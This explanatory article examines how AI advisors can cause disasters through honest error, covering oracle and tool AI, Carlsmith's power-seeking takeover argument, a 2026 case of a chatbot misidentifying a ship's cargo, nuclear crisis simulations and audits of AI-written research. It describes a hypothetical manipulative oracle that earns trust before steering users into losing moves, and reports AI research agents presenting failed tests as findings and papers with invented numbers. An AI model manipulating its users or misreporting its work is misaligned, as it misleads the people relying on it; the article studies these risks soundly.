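# Catastrophic error from AI advisors and oracles that seek no power

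## What an AI advisor is and how it can cause a disaster without seeking power

An AI advisor is an artificial intelligence system that affects the world through people who read its output and act on it. Examples include a chatbot that drafts a vaccination plan for a health ministry and a program that ranks military options for a general staff. Such a system may own nothing, operate no machines and have no aims of its own. It can still cause a disaster if the people who rely on it carry out a wrong recommendation without noticing the error. A misprinted dosage table can cause harm in a similar way, but an AI advisor can answer questions on almost any subject, including ones its readers could not have answered themselves.

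### Oracles, tools, agents and advisors

Writers on AI safety call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. According to the wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They wanted a way to limit a system far more intelligent than any human, whose goals might be flawed, and they reported "considerable challenges" even with this narrow design. Much of the later discussion was about how to contain the oracle. The entry *Oracle* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, mentions that people sometimes treat the study of oracles as the same as the study of boxed oracles, which run on an isolated computer with a narrow channel for messages.

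Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) placed the oracle among four "castes" of advanced AI. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, a sovereign acts in the world on its own initiative, and a tool is less like an agent than the other three. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, pocket calculators are already narrow oracles with superhuman ability, and an oracle may be either a tool with no goals or a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer.

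The idea of tool AI came from outside that circle. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the website gwern.net, traces it to a 2011 discussion between Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky described it more fully in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to use it or ignore it. He described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a human reader, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions scored well.

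Karnofsky distinguished the tool from the oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an agent locked in a box, or an agent whose designers had carefully given it the wish to answer helpfully. A tool, as he described it, has no wishes to restrain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied later in 2012. He mainly objected that a designer who wants a program to "show the user a plan" still has to specify what the user wants, how the program predicts consequences, how it searches among plans, and what counts as a good explanation, even though the instruction sounds simple in English. People have also disputed whether a program like Google Maps lacks goals. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16*, a thread from the same reading group, suggested that its goal is a prosaic one, to arrange the pixels on the screen so that they show the shortest route.

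The dispute over whether anything inside such a program counts as a goal matters less than it seems to for someone deciding whether to take its advice, because the advice can be wrong either way. "Oracle" describes the channel a program communicates through, "tool" and "agent" describe what it does with its calculation, and "advisor" describes how its output has effects. The same product can be an agent when it books a flight and an advisor when it drafts a memo on whether to travel.

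Karnofsky conceded as much. A tool, he wrote, may misinterpret a question, score the options poorly and put the wrong one at the top. What he ruled out was "intentional trickery or manipulation" in the way it displays its results. His two-line description shows where an honest error can enter:

- The parameter P may fail to capture what the user cares about, so that the best-scoring plan is a bad plan.
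- The data set D may be thin, out of date or biased on the very point that decides the matter.
- The calculation may be off. For any hard problem a program cannot examine every possible action, so it returns a good candidate from among those it happened to consider.
- The summary may leave out the one assumption on which everything else depends.

The human reader is supposed to catch these errors. *Tools versus agents*, a post that restates Karnofsky's distinction, imagines an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It proposes two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. The first plan is so obviously bad that nobody would pick it by accident, so the example makes human review look more reliable than it is. A subtle error, meaning a wrong output that looks right to the people who review it, would be a detail of the second plan, such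 as a wrong dose or a side effect that appears after ten years.

### The power-seeking argument, and the route that bypasses it

The best-known argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI has a different structure. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set it out in six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070, on this argument:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that combine three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives (agentic planning). And their models of the world represent fairly accurately what they would gain by holding power over people (strategic awareness).
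2. Strong incentives exist to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, yet look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
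6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The argument depends on the claim that power helps with almost any objective. An AI that plans well and understands its situation therefore has a reason to acquire resources and influence, whatever its final goal. Carlsmith first estimated the chance of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent and raised that estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

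An advisor can cause a disaster through an honest mistake with only part of this argument in place. The system needs some of the capability in the first step, because people do not stake much on the answers of a system they think is incompetent. Something like the second step must also hold, since ministries, armies and laboratories need reasons to consult the system. But the system can lack both agentic planning and strategic awareness, and steps three to five, in which a system with bad objectives seeks power and gets it, do not occur. The people who ask the question already have the power, and they use it in good faith. Carlsmith's percentages are therefore not evidence that the risk from bad advice is high or low. He states that he is examining one specific worry and that there are many others.

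The two routes also differ in what happens after the damage starts. Carlsmith contrasts a crashed plane or a melted-down reactor, whose damage is passive, with an AI that works against the people trying to contain it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. The damage from bad advice is also passive. No intelligent opponent hides or defends the error, so people can begin to correct it once they discover it. This advantage has two limits. Some consequences, such as a war or the release of a self-spreading organism, can't be undone by correcting the advice. And officials who staked their reputations on the advice may defend it themselves.

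### Honest error, manipulation and misuse

An oracle's honest, subtle errors are easy to confuse with two other ways its answers can do harm, which leads people to choose the wrong safeguard.

An oracle could cause a disaster by manipulating its users if it has a goal they do not share. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to study this in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. A chess player would receive advice from a program far stronger than either player. The program would have been trained either to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player would know the odds of each but not which program was giving the advice. Miller and colleagues reasoned that a hostile program could not just recommend blunders, because the player would stop listening. It would have to steer the game towards positions where a losing move looks attractive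 and its flaw appears only several moves later. It would need to understand both chess and how humans see a chessboard. It might also recommend strong moves for a while to gain the player's trust.

Whether an advisor is manipulative or honest affects how far its users can rely on its record and on ordinary checks. A good record is weak evidence about a manipulator, since giving good advice early on is part of the method. An honest advisor's good record is evidence about how well it will answer similar questions. Its errors also aren't aimed at the reviewer's blind spots, so an ordinary check has a fair chance of finding them. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. If developers train a system on answers that readers rated highly, they may select for answers that seem convincing, true or false, and the result can look like manipulation even though the system has no hidden goal. These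 errors still count as honest here, but they survive review more often than random slips would.

Catastrophic error can also be confused with misuse, where the advice is correct but the person who asked for it is malicious. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that people can misuse even a safely boxed oracle. The remedies are to control who may ask and what the system will answer. Greater accuracy can make misuse worse.

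Foolish use falls between misuse and honest error. *From Superinelligence* [sic], a set of notes on Bostrom's book, lists "limited protection against foolish use by operator" among the drawbacks of oracles, and the ease of boxing them among the advantages. Some of the designs it mentions restrict the oracle to yes-or-no answers or probabilities, but a reader can still act rashly on a wrong "yes."

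### Four conditions for a disaster

Honest advice can end in disaster only if the answer is wrong, review fails to catch the error, people act on the answer, and nobody can undo the result.

Karnofsky's critique contains an early example of why review may fail and why the last condition matters. He imagined that the institute had designed what it believed to be a safe superintelligent agent, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the supporting argument. He still put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90 per cent if the designers then simply switched the agent on. The figure was a personal judgement, and he admitted having no tight argument for it, but he reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He also quoted the forum commenter Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where a proof that a scheme is secure may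 contain a mistake, or the formal definition of "secure" may be wrong. Karnofsky was writing about an agent, but a government that carries out an AI's plan in a single step, without a trial, is in much the same position.

To illustrate how the conditions combine, suppose that institutions worldwide make 10,000 grave decisions a year on the advice of AI systems.

| Condition | Invented rate | Cases left per year | Safeguards that act on it |
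|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 1% of answers | 100 | Better systems; tests of accuracy on the kind of question at hand |
| The error survives review | 10% of errors | 10 | Independent verification; comparison with other AI systems and human experts |
| People act on it | 50% of missed errors | 5 | Honest statements of confidence; rules on when to act |
| Nobody can undo the result | 1% of those actions | 0.05 | Trials, staged roll-out, a preference for reversible options |

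The result is 0.05 disasters a year, or one every twenty years on average. If disasters occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 39 per cent. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easiest to halve. The number of decisions is also a factor. If institutions consult AI on ten times as many grave questions and nothing else changes, the expected rate rises to one disaster every two years, even though the advice is no worse. The table omits power-limiting measures, such as a shutdown switch or a ban on internet access, because they leave all four rates roughly unchanged unless they also change what the advisor may say or who hears it.

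The multiplication is correct only if each rate describes the cases that got through the step before. In practice people estimate the rates separately, as averages over all decisions, and this can mislead badly. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 decisions are irreversible, and that these are the novel ones, where data is scarce and reviewers have little to compare the answer with, so the advisor is wrong in 10 per cent of them and reviewers miss half of the errors. That gives ten errors, of which five go unnoticed, and if people act on half of those, 2.5 disasters a year. The other 9,900 decisions can be safe enough that the overall averages stay at 1 per cent wrong, 10 per cent missed and 50 per cent acted on, but the expected number of disasters is fifty times what multiplying those averages gives.

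One safeguard can also weaken another. Suppose an advisor gives 10,000 answers a year and its developers cut the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Reviewers who see half as many errors may trust the system more and check its answers less closely, a tendency known as automation bias. If they then miss 20 per cent of errors instead of 10 per cent, ten wrong answers a year still get past them, as many as before.

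## Judging the danger in advice on war and strategy

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a chatbot gave a wrong answer about a ship's cargo, and the error went through most of the steps that turn a mistake into a disaster. Researchers have also tested AI models in simulated nuclear crises. The incident and the simulations are both evidence of how far a government can trust AI advice about war, but both have gaps.

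### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

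According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent the report out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error. The boarding did not go ahead.

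All of this comes from people whom CNN did not name. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the regional command in Hawaii, answered CNN's requests for comment. Other outlets mostly retold CNN's story, so their number doesn't confirm it, and they differ on important details. Ynet attributes the whole account of the preparations to four sources. Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian summary, cites four sources for the plan but only two for the boarding party and two for the aircraft. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at the Pacific command, but Ynet says only that the intelligence about the manifest came from there.

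It is also unclear who caught the error. The retellings mention "officials" but don't name a unit or explain what made them look. In Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the preparations continued until officials learned that the claim was AI-generated, while in Ynet's version they found that the identification was wrong. Comparing a claim with the evidence works whoever wrote it, whereas rejecting a report because AI helped write it would also throw out accurate reports, and works only if somebody knows how the report was written.

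The first condition for a disaster, a wrong answer, seems to have been met, since one source called the report "entirely false". But CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell what kind of error this was. The chatbot may have named a material that appears nowhere in the manifest, which anyone with the manifest could have noticed. Or it may have labelled a real item with both civilian and nuclear uses as a weapons part, which perhaps only a specialist would have noticed. Nobody has said which tool the analyst used. According to the Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Without knowing which tool the analyst used and what the question was, outsiders can't test whether a newer model would make the same mistake.

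Review failed at first, and officers planned an operation based on the report the analyst sent out. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached them, or on whether the analyst knew of the error. According to the Hindustan Times, different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common way of verifying the output. The second use of AI probably made review harder, because a claim in the standard format, unlike one in a chat window, looks as if a colleague has already checked it.

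People then acted on the claim, but only in part, because commanders can recall aircraft and boarding parties. The fourth condition was never met. Boarding a harmless ship is not irreversible in itself, though it could have become so if someone aboard had resisted or China had responded with force. The source who told CNN that the report "almost started a war" was judging a chain of events that still had several steps to go.

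The most important unknown is why officials looked again. If checking the underlying evidence is a routine step before any boarding, the procedure worked, though late, and would probably stop most errors of this kind. If one officer happened to have doubts, the next error may get through. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian summary, adds that one source did not regard this as an isolated case of "hallucination" (fluent AI output that is false) in the intelligence agencies. The cases that reach the press are also likely to be the ones that somebody caught, because an unnoticed error would look like an operation based on good intelligence.

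### What crisis simulations show about advice

One incident cannot show how often AI advice on war goes wrong, so researchers have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into fictional crises and recorded the models' choices.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which a single language model played all eight fictional nations in each simulation. Each simulation ran for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. On each turn, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident at all. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases one launched a nuclear weapon. All five date from 2023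 or earlier, so the numbers are now of historical interest.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, a preprint from King's College London, used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Then, at the same time as its opponent, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the intention. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them without numbers. Payne also added accidents, so that when a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game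 would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw only the result.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons aimed at forces in the field) in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full strategic nuclear war |
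|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars were accidents. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised each action to the maximum level. Gemini chose its one full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent.

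These figures are weaker evidence about advice than they seem. Under the rules, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game, so conceding was a bad strategy. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. In both studies, each model's choice also took effect without human approval. An advisor's proposal goes to a person first, and a proposal to launch a nuclear weapon is the kind of error that person is most likely to notice.

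The forecasts in Payne's game are closer to an advisor's work. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern and forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Had Gemini been advising a government, it would have wrongly assured leaders, with plausible reasoning, that the opponent would not use nuclear weapons. The forecast followed from the opponent's record, so a careful reviewer might well have agreed with it.

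The deadline seems to have mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the rest of the scenario. Even so, a staff that tests an advisor on questions without time pressure may learn little about how it would answer in a crisis.

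The study closest to real advice is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named state. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, the options were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Changing the countries and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

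Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers, but nuclear threats were common. The share of answers that recommended either ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. On average, the models picked a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate. For three models, adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

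For someone who has to use such advice, inconsistency matters more than any of these averages. Only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs. For 24 per cent of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once can't tell from the answer that the next one might be different. Asking several times would reveal the problem, but a consistent answer isn't necessarily a good one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

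Jensen and colleagues note that they had no correct answers to grade against, that they collected no answers from human experts, and that a multiple-choice question leaves out much of what a real advisor would propose, such as asking for more information. Payne cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That study used models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced many of the models in the two newer studies as well.

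The simulations show that a model's advice can depend on the country asking, on a deadline or a dramatic sentence in the question, and on chance, but they do not give a rate at which advisors would lead governments into war. A government can test its own system for all of these effects before a crisis by asking it varied versions of the same question.

### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

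The response to a forecast of what another government will do can change the result, whereas a wrong identification of a ship's cargo stays wrong whatever anyone does about it. Suppose an advisor warns that a neighbour is about to attack. The government gathers troops at the border, and the neighbour takes this for preparation to attack and strikes first. The warning has come true, although there might have been no attack without it.

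Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Strategists have known about this problem for much longer. Payne draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed how leaders who misread each other's intentions can spiral into hostility from harmless beginnings.

An invented example shows why an advisor's good record is no protection. In it, a neighbour has a 5 per cent chance of attacking if the government does nothing and a 40 per cent chance if it mobilises. The government mobilises whenever its advisor puts the risk at 30 per cent or more.

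- An advisor that says "5 per cent" leads to no mobilisation, and the neighbour attacks in 5 crises out of 100.
- An advisor that says "40 per cent" leads to mobilisation, and the neighbour attacks in 40 crises out of 100.

Both advisors are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. Someone reviewing their past forecasts would find no fault with either, yet a government that listens to the second gets eight times as many wars.

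The same forecast can also support opposite decisions. Suppose an attack does 100 units of damage if the army is unprepared and 60 if it has mobilised. If the probability of attack is 40 per cent whatever the government does, mobilising cuts the expected damage from 40 to 24, so the government should mobilise. If the probability is 40 per cent only because of the mobilisation, as in the example, the expected damage is 5 if the government stays put and 24 if it mobilises. A forecast of "a 40 per cent risk of attack" does not distinguish these cases, so the government needs a separate forecast for each option.

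Those two forecasts are hard to make from the historical record. Governments mostly mobilise when they already have reason to fear an attack, so attacks often follow mobilisations that did not provoke them. An AI system that learns from such a record may exaggerate the danger of mobilising, and so may a human historian. A warning can also lead to a mobilisation that deters the attack. The forecast then looks like a false alarm, and officials may trust a good advisor less the next time.

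Payne's games contain something like this spiral. At least one accidental escalation happened in 86 per cent of them, and the opponent, who could not know it was an accident, had to respond to what looked like a deliberate move. The models could describe the danger well. In one game Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. In another it described an extremely dangerous spiral and then ordered a large nuclear campaign anyway, because backing down would make it look weak. A staff officer who reads a sensible paragraph about the risks of escalation therefore cannot assume that the recommendation below it takes them into account.

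The report on the Chinese ship could have had a similar effect. Boarding the ship could not have made the report's claim about its cargo true. But readers might also have inferred that China was helping a US enemy build nuclear weapons, and if American troops had seized the ship on a false charge, China might have become more willing to give that help.

### Human analysts get things wrong too

Governments went to war on bad intelligence before they had AI advisors. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country, found no stockpiles of these weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. In 2004 the US Senate's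 intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them.

All four conditions held. The answer was wrong, the review by several agencies did not stop it, the government went to war, and nobody could undo the war. People still dispute how much the estimate mattered, since President George W. Bush's administration may have already decided on war. The CIA's error about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy closely resembles the ship case. The agency took them for parts of centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. The analysts who misread the tubes were experienced and had time and access to experts.

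Errors by people acting quickly are at least as common. Air Force Times (2025) describes a Navy investigation into a US warship that fired on American jets after its crew mistook a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship missile. Someone on the radio asked the ship to stop shooting.

A chatbot's errors should therefore be judged against what analysts would have done without it, and AI can improve their work. Fortune (2024) reported that a Silicon Valley company's use of AI to study the Chinese fentanyl trade produced results that far exceeded human-only analysis. A government that refuses such tools would miss some real threats, and a missed threat can also end in disaster. No study in this field has measured whether intelligence staff make more or fewer grave errors with AI than without it, but it is possible to describe how AI changes the conditions under which errors go uncaught.

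The first change is speed. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", according to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*. Știrile ProTV adds that some older officials think AI has put pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence more quickly, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. In a spiral between two states, speed also leaves less time for someone to stop it. Suppose a false warning leads one state to raise its readiness, and each side answers the other's last step with one 1.2 times as large. The tenth reply is then about six times the size of the first step. AI can make this worse without changing that factor, by shortening the time between replies. If each reply takes two days, diplomats have almost three weeks to find out that the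 warning was false. If each takes two hours, they have less than a day.

The volume of use also adds to the danger. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If only one in 100,000 of 20 million prompts fed into a decision about the use of force, there would be 200 such decisions. The number of people who can check the results does not grow with the number of prompts. The Decoder reported that the US military had used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note that one was a school. In the same article, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led much of the Pentagon's early work on AI, describes targeting as a career that withered over two decades and says that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the posts.

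AI also makes a weak claim look professional with almost no effort. Officials have always been able to do this by hand, as in 2002, when the public version of the Iraq estimate left out much of the doubt in the secret one. But when a person had to write every report, a polished one at least suggested that an analyst had spent time on the subject. The analyst in the ship case got the format without necessarily doing that work. The secret 2002 estimate also recorded the disagreement of the State Department's intelligence bureau about the nuclear programme. A chatbot's answer includes no such dissent unless somebody asks for the opposite case, and a second agency that consults the same model may add little.

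AI advice is easier to investigate than human advice in one respect. If the agency has kept the prompt, the documents and the exact version of the model, investigators can ask the chatbot the same question a hundred times with small changes, which nobody can do with the analysts of 2002.

Even if AI makes reports more accurate, more errors can get past reviewers if it also increases the number of reports. Suppose that analysts write 1,000 reports a year, 4 per cent of them wrong, and that reviewers have time to check 500 thoroughly. If the reviewers choose at random and find every error in the reports they check, they miss 20 wrong reports on average. With AI, the analysts write 3,000 reports, and only 2 per cent are wrong. The reviewers can still check only 500, so they miss 50 of the 60 wrong reports.

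The result changes if reviewers choose reports by consequence and check every one that someone proposes to use as grounds for force. There may be only a hundred of these, few enough for reviewers to handle. However, a report about a ship's cargo may not look like one of them when the analyst files it. It becomes one when a commander starts planning to board the ship, so reviewers have to check again then, before the aircraft take off.

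## Judging the danger in scientific and technical advice

Companies, doctors and farmers copy results that seem to work, so a wrong answer about a drug, a crop or a material can do harm in thousands of places, while a wrong report about a ship's cargo can lead to one wrong boarding.

### How a flaw can spread before it shows

People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1957 a West German company began to sell the sedative thalidomide, which doctors in many countries also gave to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies, and the company withdrew it in late 1961. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants from the 1930s because the gases neither burn nor poison people. But chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British researchers reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. An advisor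 asked in 1935 for a safe refrigerant could have recommended these gases, and the recommendation could have passed every test that anyone then thought to run.

The damage depends on how fast a product spreads compared with how soon its flaw appears. Suppose a product starts with 1,000 users and their number doubles every three months. If the flaw appears within a month, about 1,300 people have used the product. If it takes three years, the number has doubled twelve times and about 4 million people have used it. If the number doubled every six months instead, 64,000 people would have used it after three years.

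Rare harms are also hard to detect early. A treatment that injures one patient in 10,000 would injure 100,000 people if a billion used it, but a trial with 3,000 people would have only a 26 per cent chance of including a case.

When everyone adopts something with a flaw, no unaffected places remain to compare with or fall back on. In 1970 most American maize carried an inherited trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but left the plants vulnerable to one strain of fungus, which destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop. Seed companies recovered by returning to maize without the trait. Nobody has that option with a living thing that spreads by itself, such as the cane toads that Australian officials released in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane.

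### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

An AI advisor can propose and score far more candidates than a human team could. A larger search finds better candidates, but it also finds more that the scoring overrates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate.

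In the proof, option *i* has a true value μᵢ and an estimate Vᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ averages zero. The option with the highest estimate is *w*, for winner, and the option with the highest true value is *b*.

- V_w is at least as high as V_b, because *w* has the highest estimate.
- V_b equals μ_b on average, because its error averages zero.
- μ_b is at least as high as μ_w, because *b* is truly best.

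On average, the winner's estimate is therefore at least μ_b, which is at least the winner's true value. So although each option's estimate is unbiased, the winner's estimate is too high on average unless the truly best option always wins.

The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration from Smith and Winkler in which three options are each worth zero and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 100 such options it averages about 2.5, which is entirely error.

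Usually some candidates really are better than others. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, then on average half of the winner's lead comes from its true value and half from error, because each estimate is the sum of the two and the choice depends only on that sum.

| Candidates | All equal in truth: winner looks too good by | True values vary as much as errors: apparent lead over the average | Real part of that lead |
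|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A larger search is still worth doing in this case because it increases the real part of the lead, but it also increases the disappointment. For bell-shaped distributions, the real share of the lead is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, only a fifth of the lead is real.

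Occasional gross errors can make a larger search produce a worse choice. Suppose a simulator scores every candidate exactly, except that a bug adds 10 points to one score in 1,000. In a search of 100 candidates, the winner has an inflated score about 10 per cent of the time. A search of 10,000 contains about ten inflated scores, so the winner almost certainly has one. Its true value is then about 1.5 points above average, while the best candidate's is 3.9. The smaller search would usually find a better candidate than this. If the score also counts safety, the search favours candidates whose dangers the simulator underestimates.

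Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and they call this "disciplined skepticism". Suppose treatments of some kind have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Treatment A has an estimate of 3 from a poor study with an error of 2, and treatment B has an estimate of 1.5 from a good study with an error of 0.5. The Bayesian adjustment keeps 20 per cent of A's estimate, or 0.6, and 80 per cent of B's, or 1.2, so B is the better choice.

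A decision-maker can also have the chosen candidate retested on new data. The second estimate played no part in the choice, so its errors do not favour that candidate. This fails if both tests share a flaw, for example because they use the same faulty simulator. Anyone who receives a recommendation should therefore ask how many candidates the system considered and whether anyone has retested the chosen one.

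### Errors in research done by AI

How often AI systems get science wrong depends on the kind of work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of AI on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

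The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug, but their judgement was poor. They began with sensible hypotheses, tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, then dropped them and presented the negative results as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, so these were honest errors.

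The study has only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions, but developers have since released stronger models. The study's most useful lesson is that "we found no harmful effect" reads the same whether or not the trial could have detected the harm. A product whose flaw appears late can therefore reach the market based on a trial that could not have detected it.

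Most readers have only the paper when they judge a scientific claim. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises an audit by Luo and colleagues that used a balanced set of cases, including some with hidden flaws in method, either natural or planted. Reviewers with only the manuscript judged 53.7 per cent of cases correctly, hardly better than chance. With material from the research process as well, they judged 81.5 per cent correctly. The same paper reports an earlier audit by Beel and colleagues (2025), in which five of twelve AI-run experiments failed and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

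Other audits from 2026 point the same way:

- *ScientistOne* (2026) examined 75 AI-written papers and found invented references (up to 21 per cent) and descriptions of methods that nobody had used. Its authors were promoting their own competing system.
- *Beyond Execution* (2026) had AI systems reproduce 30 published experiments. The most common failures were incomplete execution (53.3 per cent) and unannounced changes to the experimental plan (20 per cent). A program can finish without an error message in both cases.
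- *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which automated reviewers rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a major conference. Reviewers who also looked at the underlying material found that rating too generous.

Each of these figures depends on the systems and tasks the auditors chose, so none is an error rate for AI-assisted science in general. But they support demanding the code, data and logs along with the paper.

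Peer review can miss such errors too. According to the blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the journal *Physics Letters B* published an article based on ideas from GPT-5, and the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim concluded after studying it for a while that it was nonsense. He expects more such papers to pass review "because they look technically correct".

### Errors in mathematics done by AI

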